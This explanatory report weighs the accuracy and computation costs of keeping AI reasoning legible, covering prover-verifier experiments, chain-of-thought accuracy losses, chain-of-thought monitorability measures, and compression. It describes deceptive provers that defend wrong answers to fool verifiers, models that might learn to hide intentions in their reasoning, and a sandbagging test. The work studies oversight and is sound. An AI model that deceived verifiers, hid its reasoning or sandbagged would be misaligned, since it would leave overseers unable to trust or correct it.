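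A reader may also be able to check more by asking questions. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science problems in exchanges of up to 12 rounds with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was told that its opponent was weaker and instructed to keep up a convincing defence.

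Those are low rates for difficult questions, but a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 0%, so the test is of little use without the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers. The test also covered only two ways of deceiving the verifier, whereas the sneaky provers of 2024 could search for others over thousands of training steps.

### Newer models that write long reasoning

Many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them mainly on whether the answer is right. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use that reasoning. They collected about 84,000 chains of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each chain and recorded how often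 the small models could finish the problem correctly.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems, but its reasoning ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness to the small models. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. There were exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked joint third for accuracy and first for usefulness.

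The pattern is weaker if each model counts only once. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks for accuracy and usefulness is about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. Roytburg and colleagues also compared finished models from different developers, and these models differ in many ways besides accuracy. Their study is a reason to doubt that more capable models will become legible without special training, but it doesn't measure a legibility tax.

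### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. The small program at its core that checks proofs is almost impossible to fool, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *FormalProofBench* (2026) points out that a Lean proof either passes or fails, whereas solutions in ordinary language can contain subtle errors that both people and language models miss.

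A correct final answer is poor evidence of a valid proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) examined the proofs behind correct final answers and found that models with similar final-answer accuracy differed greatly in how often their proofs were valid. The experiments on school mathematics graded only the final answer, so they would have missed that difference.

Writing for Lean has been expensive in lost performance. The table compares proofs or answers in ordinary language with proofs that Lean accepted.

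| Test | Ordinary language | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| *The Open Proof Corpus*, university competition problems | Almost 83% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Under 19% (best open model), 50% (Seed-Prover, a private system) |

*CAM-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in computational and applied mathematics. Leading models solved 70.0% to 83.8% of the problems correctly in ordinary language, with one attempt per problem. In Lean, the best model without feedback from the checker, DeepSeek-v4-pro, succeeded on 19.67%, even with 32 attempts per problem.

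These gaps only roughly measure how much requiring legibility lowers performance. The competition results compare different systems, and graders of ordinary proofs may overlook mistakes that Lean would catch. If they do, part of the gap comes from incorrect proofs that the graders accepted, rather than from a real drop in performance.

*MA-ProofBench* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it gave the same models the same problems in both forms. On most problems, the models wrote an ordinary proof first and then translated it into Lean, much as Kim and Lee's system separates solving from explaining. GPT-5.5 judged 90 of GLM-5.1's ordinary proofs fully correct at the easier of two levels and 75 at the harder. GLM-5.1's success rate in Lean was close to zero, even with 32 attempts. *MA-ProofBench* concluded that the difficulty lay in expressing the reasoning as code that Lean would accept.

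Dividing the work into two steps therefore did not remove the performance loss on these problems. In school mathematics, a translator can rearrange a few lines of arithmetic and keep the answer. Translating into Lean takes mathematical skill as well as clear writing, because the translator has to supply every detail that a mathematician would skip and work within Lean's rules and library of known results.

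The performance loss should shrink as translators improve, and Seed-Prover's 50% already shows how much it depends on the system. Some newer tests let a model run its proof through Lean, read the error messages and try again. *FormalProofBench* allows up to 40 such exchanges per problem. A human reader would soon lose patience with that many attempts, but checking them all by computer takes little computing.

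A proof written for Lean may be illegible to people. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result can check that the formal statement matches what she meant and let Lean check the proof. If she wants to know why the statement is true, she will need another translation, written for people, and Lean can't check whether it is clear.

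## When writing out its reasoning makes a language model less accurate

Kim and Lee's translator could not make an answer worse, because the solver had already found it. A language model that writes a chain of thought produces the reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning can change the answer. In arithmetic, the reasoning usually improves the answer, but on some other tasks the same model is more accurate when it answers immediately.

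### Why written steps usually help

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a limited amount of computation for each. To answer 37 × 48 immediately, it has to finish the calculation before it writes the first digit. If it first writes 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296, those results become part of its input, and it only has to add them.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compiles results from 110 papers, with 1,218 comparisons between written reasoning and direct answers. Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words, by 12.3 points in mathematics and by 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without it.

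Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave a similar result. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Written steps helped mainly with carrying it out. Models did even better when they wrote only the plan and an ordinary solver program did the calculations.

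Whatever the model writes, including its mistakes, becomes part of its input. A false statement early in the reasoning can therefore lead to a wrong answer that the model would have avoided by answering directly.

### Artificial grammars

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such losses in accuracy in tasks where psychologists had found that deliberating or explaining makes people perform worse. They tested models from 2024 on six of these tasks, with and without written reasoning.

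One task used finite-state grammars, which are small networks of points joined by arrows. Each arrow is labeled with a letter, and any path from start to finish spells a valid string. People can learn to recognize valid strings without being able to say what the strings have in common.

Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each, they gave GPT-4o 15 valid strings and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. They tested 44 new strings per grammar, half of them valid and half with one letter changed, so guessing would get 50% right. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first.

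In one published example, GPT-4o wrote that all 15 strings had seven letters, then rejected DGBDQC because it had only six. But just six of the 15 strings had seven letters, and DGBDQC was valid. The model had adopted a rule that was easy to state. Its direct answers must have relied on something better, probably which letters tend to follow one another. Even when the researchers told it to look for pairs of neighbouring letters as it reasoned, it got only 68.4% right.

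Liu and colleagues report their largest gap between two different models, GPT-4o answering directly and OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering. On 440 of the questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0% and o1-preview scored 57.7%. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot prove that reasoning caused the 36-point gap. Reasoning probably caused most of the gap, though, because GPT-4o's own score fell from 94.0% to 62.5% on a subset of the same size when it wrote out its reasoning.

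Most of the other models lost between 2 and 9 points, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost none. Several could drop only a little because their accuracy was already low without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored only 53.5%.

### Faces and exceptions

For the face task, Liu and colleagues generated 500 problems with an image model. Each problem showed one face and five candidates, one of whom was the same person. All the people in a problem matched on seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair type, so a description using those features could not identify the right one. All six models tested did worse when they reasoned in words, although one model's difference could easily have been chance. Even without reasoning, two of the six scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

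The parallel with the witnesses who described a robber is loose, because the witnesses had to remember him, while the models had the first photograph in their input throughout. In a further test on 100 problems, the candidates differed in features such as hair colour, which should have made verbal descriptions more useful. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 61% to 32%, a larger loss than in the main test. The limits of verbal description therefore can't fully explain the loss.

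The third task adapted Williams and colleagues' experiments on learning categories with exceptions. A model had to sort ten vehicles into two classes. A description such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris" usually indicated the right class, but about one vehicle in five was an exception. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate. The model received feedback after every guess and repeated the list until it got all ten right in one pass, or until it had completed 15 passes. Its earlier guesses and the feedback stayed in its input, so after the first pass it could identify each vehicle's class by matching the plate.

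The table gives results without and then with written reasoning for the four models that took both the grammar and face tests.

| Model | Grammars, correct | Faces, correct | Passes to learn the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% / 64.4% | 64.0% / 51.2% | 2.9 / 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% / 62.7% | 44.0% / 29.6% | 2.4 / 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% / 67.7% | 97.8% / 94.8% | 2.3 / 6.4 |
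| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% / 62.0% | 66.0% / 54.6% | Not tested |

GPT-4o needed 331% more passes when it wrote out its reasoning, and it often never learned the whole list. It stopped improving at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following the general rule alone. Reasoning did improve its accuracy on the first pass, when it had not yet seen any of the plates.

Better instructions removed this loss. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on the plate and check whether it had appeared before, the model learned the list by the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without written reasoning. The model had been reasoning about the wrong things, and the researchers could redirect it because they knew what it should look for. In the grammar task, their hint about pairs of letters recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

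### Three tasks where the human deficit did not carry over

Explaining how two contradictory statements could both be true makes people worse at noticing the contradiction, but reasoning first raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such problems from 53.2% to 93.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have learned formal logic from their training text, whereas the human participants had no training in it. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the most accurate models without reasoning, were about 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate on the two larger datasets when they reasoned first.

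In the second task, people see a glass of water and an empty glass of a different size. They estimate how high to fill the empty one so that, when both glasses tilt, the water reaches both rims at the same angle. They do better when they imagine the movement than when they think it through in words. The models scored between 35% and 42% when they answered directly, and reasoning made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because models have no experience of movement for verbal reasoning to interfere with. The test had only 100 problems, so it could have missed a moderate loss in accuracy.

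The third task was to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. In the original experiment, people who thought about the choice did worse than people who were distracted by another task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from reasoning, and Claude 3 Opus also gained. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can consult every feature while it adds up the advantages, whereas a person has to rely on memory. The original finding about people may also be wrong, since later and larger experiments found no advantage for distraction.

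Liu and colleagues add that their changes to the tasks may have removed the effect in these three cases. Their explanations are plausible, but they did not test them separately.

To check whether human failures are a useful guide to where reasoning makes models less accurate, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues. They drew 100,000 random sets of 50 from the 378, and none showed as large an average loss in accuracy. Tasks on which thinking hurts people's performance are therefore a good place to look for losses in models. The comparison can't show how common such losses are in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks likely to produce them.

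### Patterns that models use but do not state

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined why written reasoning can make a pattern harder for a model to find. They tested 16 models on nine datasets that required working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Direct answers were about 5 points more accurate on average than answers given after written reasoning.

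Reasoning lowered accuracy partly because it separated the examples from the answer. When the researchers moved the finished reasoning in front of the examples, accuracy rose, though not to the level of direct answers. Making models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering also generally lowered accuracy, and longer recitations lowered it more. On two of the datasets, however, meaningless filler reduced accuracy less than reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning must have mattered too.

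The models were worse at stating the right rule than at applying it once they had it. On MiniSCAN, a dataset built on an invented language, 16.7% of their answers after written reasoning were right, but they both stated and applied the rule correctly only 5.3% of the time. So in many cases a model wrote down the wrong rule and still gave the right answer. Zheng and colleagues infer that it was using a pattern it had not stated. A reader therefore can't conclude that an answer is wrong just because the reasoning contains an error.

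### Models trained to reason

Developers have since trained models to write much longer reasoning, which might let them test a rule and discard it. Zheng and colleagues tried three such models on three of their datasets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 26.5% that DeepSeek-V3 got by answering directly. OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B did worse than all four models that answered directly. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as much text, so even matching a direct answer's accuracy took far more computation. As before, these comparisons are between different models.

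Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model set to low effort. GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate at learning finite-state grammars from feedback. But in a test with invented nouns, o3-mini used the regular plural ending much as human adults did, and it could often name the ending afterwards. GPT-4o never named it correctly. The reasoning model did better when there was a simple rule to state, but the two models differ in too many other ways to show that reasoning caused these differences.

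Several tests on other tasks also give mixed results:

- *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that poorly structured reasoning could make models worse at inferring hidden rules in four games. Giving the reasoning more structure improved accuracy.
- *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what other people know or believe. Long reasoning did harm on complex questions, while on simpler ones extra effort made no significant difference.
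- *SyntaxBench* (2026) ran the same models with reasoning switched on and off, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. On tasks involving individual characters, reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B.

Accuracy depends on how much a model reasons as well as whether it reasons at all. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer and then falls. A test that uses only one length can therefore find a gain or a loss in the same model, depending on the length chosen.

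### Images and the newest models

In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested 15 open models and six of the strongest closed ones on questions about pictures, such as which of two objects is nearer. The main comparison covered eight of the open models on 2,850 questions. Short written reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in six of them, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it in one. Much of the loss came from a set of drawings in which the nearer shape was also the larger. Without those drawings, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

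Zhang showed that the models' answers followed their written reasoning more than the picture. He took 151 photographs with questions about left and right, so that mirroring a photograph reversed the correct answer. When seven open models answered directly, their answers usually changed with the photograph. They averaged about 70 on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture and 0 means the answer ignores the picture. When he kept the reasoning a model had written for the original photograph, removed its conclusion, and substituted the mirrored photograph, the average fell to about 3.

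While three of the models were writing a false statement about which shape in a picture was in front, a simple classifier could recover the true order from their internal numbers with about 90% accuracy. When Zhang replaced a model's first claim with a true one, five of six models were 14 to 35 points more accurate than when they answered directly. These results are the most direct evidence that a model can lose information by putting it into words, because the correct information was still inside the model when it wrote the false statement.

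Writing out their reasoning also made many of the models rely less on a poor rule of thumb, that the lower object in a picture is nearer. On pictures where height did not show which object was nearer, three of the seven smaller models became 3.5 to 4.8 points more accurate. As with the people who explained their choices, the effect on accuracy depended on whether the new basis for the answer was better than the old one.

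Written reasoning did not hurt the six closed models, whose descriptions of the pictures were as accurate as their direct answers. When Zhang changed the picture to contradict their earlier text, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon based their answers on the new picture. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which he ran with reasoning switched off, relied on their earlier text, as the open models did. It is unclear whether the first three did better because they could reason again before answering or because of some other difference.

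The strongest models therefore no longer lose accuracy on these questions, but many open models still do, including one with 32 billion parameters. We can't tell from Zhang's pictures whether the newest models would still lose accuracy on Liu and colleagues' grammars, where the pattern itself is hard to put into words.

### Reasoning in words and satisfying a reader

The researchers in these experiments asked models for reasoning but marked only the final answer, so a confused explanation did not itself lower a model's score. Similarly, the reasons given by the women choosing posters went into a bin. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their helpful prover for persuading a verifier.

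A reader might even have reduced the loss, because anyone who counted the letters in GPT-4o's examples would have seen that its rule about seven letters was false and could have sent the answer back. The subtraction in these studies does not account for such corrections.

A person can also ask for the reason after the answer, which protects accuracy but, as with human decision-makers, may produce a less faithful account. To measure how much requiring readable reasoning reduces accuracy, researchers would have to let a model reason in both conditions and require the reasoning to be readable in only one.

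## The price of keeping a model's chain of thought readable

When developers train a language model to reason, they usually reward it only for right answers. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the right ones more likely. This works whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. Developers want to follow it because a model that cheats on a task often writes down its plan to do so. To keep the reasoning readable, they may have to accept lower accuracy or higher running costs, or give up some designs.

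### Why reasoning can become hard to read

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, so they tend to reason in ordinary language. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that later training used to reinforce this habit, because people had written or rated nearly all the text in it. Training that rewards only right answers does not reinforce the habit, which may weaken as developers use more of this kind of training.

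Every token takes computation, and a developer who penalizes long reasoning to save money may teach the model to skip steps that a reader needs.

A model may also reason at least as well in a mixture of languages as in one. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reasons in Chinese but writes the English word "undefined" when a division has no answer. The English word takes one token, while each Chinese equivalent takes two and is more ambiguous. A private abbreviation could save tokens in the same way.

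Li and colleagues compared models from the same series on mathematics problems in Chinese. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which learned from answers that people had written or rated, switched languages on 8.8% of the problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, which was trained to reach correct answers, switched on 77.4% of them, about seven times per problem on average. In another model, switching increased during this kind of training. Its mixed-language attempts were correct more often than its single-language ones at the same problems, so training reinforced them.

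Reasoning can also move out of the text and into the internal computation a model does before it writes each token. A larger model does more of this computation per token. But in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a late stage of the computation can return to an early stage only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last has to pass through the text. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to.

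### Monitorability, legibility and coverage

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model used a hint or cheated on a test. Monitorability therefore depends on the skill of the monitor, which may be a person or another model, as well as on what the monitored model writes.

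A chain of thought can be fully monitorable without being fully faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its account is incomplete, but any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work.

Testing monitors on many kinds of behaviour takes a lot of computation, so Emmons and colleagues proposed a check that takes less. Another language model gives each chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4, one for legibility and one for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in a language the user can't read would score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

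They grade only hard problems that the model solved. The model may not have needed its chain of thought to solve an easy problem, and when it fails a problem, a confused chain of thought may reflect a lack of ability rather than hidden reasoning.

Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. So their developers had kept reasoning readable on the problems tested, either with little loss of performance or with a loss that had already occurred during training. The test does not cover models that are trying to mislead the reader.

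### Accuracy: keeping to one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek paid a small price of this kind when it trained its reasoning model R1. An earlier version, R1-Zero, had learned almost entirely from rewards for right answers, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers added a second reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

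*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. The test used a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, and it did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

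Comparing R1 with R1-Zero gives larger but less reliable figures. An intermediate version of R1, trained on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, solved 59.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples, and after further training the finished R1 reached 79.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 finished about 4 points below R1-Zero. The two models were trained so differently that none of these gaps measures how much readable reasoning reduces performance.

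Li and colleagues found a clearer loss when they prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English while solving 500 mathematics problems posed in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the model had learned to rely on English before they imposed the restriction, whereas DeepSeek's small model could adapt during training. The same restriction made QwQ-32B-Preview more accurate on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, perhaps because most such questions in its training data were in Chinese.

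The price seems to depend on how well the model reasons in the reader's language. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. Speakers of less common languages are likely to pay more:

- *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a clear drop in accuracy when models reasoned only in Korean. Reasoning in English with key terms left in Korean usually did better than either language alone.
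- *Think Natively* (2025) reports that accuracy rose when the researchers stopped rewarding a model for using the language of the question. The model then answered every question in English.
- *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reasoning drifts back to the main language of a model's original training text as reinforcement learning continues.

A developer can avoid much of this loss by letting the model reason in its best language and having another program translate the reasoning for the user. Like Kim and Lee's translator, this program can't make the answer worse. An automated monitor that reads both languages doesn't need the translation. A model's private shorthand would be harder to translate because no dictionary of it exists.

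### Computation: a smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI tested whether making a model's chain of thought easier to monitor takes more computation. It trained models of different sizes, using about a hundred times as much computation in the initial training of the largest as in that of the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much it writes before answering, and compared the monitorability of models that did equally well on standard tests.

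A small model that reasoned for a long time could perform as well as a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One would expect this if the large model did more of its reasoning between tokens instead of in its written chain of thought. But the small model needed more computation in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

OpenAI also uses the term for lost capability, because a developer could have spent the extra computation on letting the large model reason for longer. These invented figures show how the two meanings are related:

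| Choice | Computation per token | Tokens written | Total computation | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70% |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 10 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 73% |
| Small model, long reasoning | 2 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 70% |

A developer who replaces the large model, reasoning briefly, with the small model needs 60% more computation to reach the same accuracy. The small model is 3 percentage points less accurate than the best use of the same computation would be. OpenAI describes the real loss in capability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger.

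OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. The medium-sized model's results noticeably did not fit the pattern of the others. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

The comparison also leaves out waiting time. In the invented example, the small model writes five times as many tokens as the large model with the same amount of computation. Each token takes less computation, but a model has to write tokens one after another, so the user might wait longer. The delay matters more in a conversation than in an overnight job.

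Asking a model questions afterwards may take less extra computation, because a developer could do it only in cases worth investigating. OpenAI had its models answer follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, with the original reasoning still in their input. In preliminary results, this generally made the models easier to monitor, especially if they had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the chain of thought the models produced while answering, and monitors that saw only the answers gained less.

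### Length: what compression removes

Developers who want to save computation may instead train a model to reason more briefly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured what this did to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They had the model attempt each science question eight times and rewarded correct answers. If all eight were correct, they reduced the reward for attempts longer than the median. The longest attempt could lose up to the full reward for a correct answer.

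In one test, the median chain of thought shrank from 681 tokens to 230, a saving of about two-thirds. To score monitorability, the researchers had another language model grade legibility and coverage on Emmons and colleagues' scales, then took the geometric mean:

monitorability = √(legibility × coverage)

A chain of thought that scores 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage gets 2 on this measure, rather than the ordinary average of 2.5, so good writing can't fully make up for missing steps. On GPQA-Diamond, the average score fell about 8%, from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4, but the gap to a perfect score grew by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.206 to 0.520.

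Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore the lost information without undoing the compression. Their method rewards a chain of thought for making its own output easier to predict:

reward = [log P(output after its own reasoning) − log of the average P(output) over all the reasoning sampled for that question] ÷ length of the output

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought, but 0.2 on average over all the chains of thought for that question. The difference between the log probabilities is log 4, or about 1.39. If every chain of thought made the answer equally likely, the difference would be zero, and a monitor could not predict the answer any better by reading the reasoning. Training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, and a penalty discourages the model from giving familiar words new meanings.

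The table shows the effects on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam) and 60 AIME problems. It lists accuracy for the original, compressed and retrained models, in that order.

| Test | Monitorability before and after compression | Loss recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 / 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4% / 44.3% / 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 / 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6% / 75.5% / 76.7% |
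| AIME | 3.869 / 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9% / 58.8% / 64.2% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the developer regained more than half of the lost monitorability by giving up about a fifth of the token savings. Making the compressed model more readable used more tokens, but accuracy rose on all three tests.

Compression was a poor choice for hard problems. It lowered accuracy on AIME by 19 percentage points, although Anwar and colleagues call its effect on accuracy slight. The model, like its readers, probably needed some of the missing steps. Less compression would have preserved more accuracy and kept the reasoning more readable.

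The size of the recovery is uncertain because the paper's figures don't agree. A separate comparison of training methods gives the retrained model 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond, lower than the compressed model's 3.480. The scores for the other two tests show the same discrepancy. The researchers may have graded the two sets of results differently, but if the scores are on the same scale, there was no recovery. The grader was a language model, so people might not find the retrained model's reasoning easier to follow.

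Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to the original, uncompressed model, whose reasoning was already readable. On GPQA-Diamond, its chains of thought grew from about 71 sentences to between 81 and 115, an increase of 14% to 62%, depending on how much change the researchers allowed. Its accuracy stayed within a point of where it started.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A larger performance loss may come from rejecting latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal numbers back into the computation and can reason at length without writing out the steps.

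A model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of text can carry more information from one step to the next. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities can hold at most about 17 bits, while a list of several thousand numbers can hold far more. The model could keep two possible approaches in its numbers at once, but in text it usually has to write about one at a time. Reasoning in numbers might also avoid some of the errors that models make when they put a picture or a pattern into words.

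These are reasons to expect a gain, but they don't show how large it would be. Korbak and colleagues cite latent-reasoning designs from 2024 and 2025 but report no measured advantage over models that reason in words. They suggest studying hybrids, which would do part of their reasoning in text people could read.

Developers also give up some ways of training a model that reasons in words. They could reward valid steps or penalize offensive passages in the chain of thought, but the model might then learn to hide its intentions, a risk Kirchner and colleagues warned about. According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong direct pressure on its models' chains of thought. DeepSeek's language reward is a mild form of such pressure, so it could make reasoning less informative while making it more legible.

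Korbak and colleagues warn against making this restraint absolute. Some direct training of the reasoning might make models behave much better, and a developer who had promised never to try it would lose that benefit. They also suggest that, if monitorability falls during training, a developer might release an earlier version of the model. That version would lack whatever the model had learned since.

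### The position in late 2026

In its 2025 study, OpenAI followed two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and found that monitorability changed little, apart from an increase near the start. It warned that much larger runs might have a different effect. In April 2026, OpenAI promised to report monitorability in the documents released with its new reasoning models, as long as it relies on reading their reasoning for safety. It also added results for GPT-5.4 and three older models.

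OpenAI has since said that monitorability decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so the high scores of 2025 can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

A monitorability score can fall even when the reasoning is no less readable. In the 2025 study, a test of sandbagging (deliberately giving wrong answers) appeared to show monitorability falling late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the test was mostly picking up ordinary mistakes. They changed the method to discard such cases.

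Even if the decrease is real, OpenAI would still have to measure how much extra computation reversing it requires and how much accuracy, if any, is lost. To do that, the company would have to restore the earlier level, perhaps by running a smaller model for longer or by retraining Astra. The published estimates come from smaller or older models, and Astra could need more computation or lose more accuracy.

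## When the cost is worth paying

A readable system that makes more mistakes than an unreadable one can still be the better choice if people who read its reasons catch enough of those mistakes. How many they need to catch depends on how much less accurate the readable system is, how much harm an uncaught mistake does, and how much time and money it takes to deal with a doubtful case.

### A break-even calculation

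The figures in this example are illustrative. An office can choose between an unreadable system that decides 80% of cases correctly and a readable one that decides 60% correctly. These are roughly the accuracies of the provers trained for correctness alone and for checkability, respectively. Each uncaught error costs 1 unit. A checker who doubts an answer can refer the case to a specialist, who always decides it correctly and costs 0.1 units per case.

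If nobody can check the unreadable system, it loses 0.20 per case. The readable system is wrong in 40% of cases. Its checker catches a share d of those errors and also refers 5% of the correct answers by mistake, so the loss per case is:

loss = 0.4 × (1 − d) + 0.4 × d × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.403 − 0.36d

The three terms are uncaught errors, referrals of real errors, and false alarms. The total falls below 0.20 once d exceeds about 0.56, so the readable system is worth its lower accuracy only if the checker catches more than half of the errors.

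People can sometimes catch errors without being given reasons, for example when a system lists a father as younger than his daughter. If they catch 30% of the unreadable system's errors, with the same rate of false alarms, its loss falls to 0.15. The readable system's checker then has to catch about 70% of its errors to match that loss. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| System | Errors caught | Errors left | Cases referred | Total cost |
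|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Unreadable | 30% | 140 | 100 | 150 |
| Readable | 50% | 200 | 230 | 223 |
| Readable | 60% | 160 | 270 | 187 |
| Readable | 80% | 80 | 350 | 115 |

The result depends on how much loss each referral adds. If each referral added 0.5 instead of 0.1, the readable system would lose 0.215 per case even if the checker caught every error, so the office should keep the unreadable system. At 0.1, the office could refer every case and lose only 0.10 per case, which is better than the readable system unless its checker catches more than 84% of errors. The example therefore makes sense only if there are too few specialists to see everyone.

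Reducing the loss of accuracy makes the biggest difference. If a translator could make the 80% system readable without changing its answers, the checker would need to catch only about 2% of the errors to offset the false alarms.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they are often correlated. Suppose two checkers each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 40% do, and the second checker adds nothing. Two language models trained on much the same text may well miss the same errors, so an office can't assume that a second model will catch what the first one missed.

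Counting every error as 1 unit of harm also hides rare catastrophes. If one error in 10,000 does 10,000 units of harm, the average harm per error doubles. A trial of the unreadable system on 1,000 cases would produce about 200 errors, with only a 2% chance that any was catastrophic, so the office would probably conclude that errors were half as harmful as they are. Readable reasons are more valuable here if they let someone spot a dangerous rule before it does damage.

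The most serious omission is deliberate deception. Researchers usually measure how many honest mistakes a checker catches, but someone trying to deceive her will look for the mistakes she misses. An official who takes a bribe may prepare a better file for the crooked contract than for the honest ones. If d fell to zero, the readable system in the example would lose 0.403 per case, twice as much as the unreadable one.

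### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Many experiments have tested teams in which an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a weakness in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In those studies, the AI system would have done better without the person. For example, people recognized fake hotel reviews 51% of the time unaided and about 75% with the system's help, but the system alone got 87% right.

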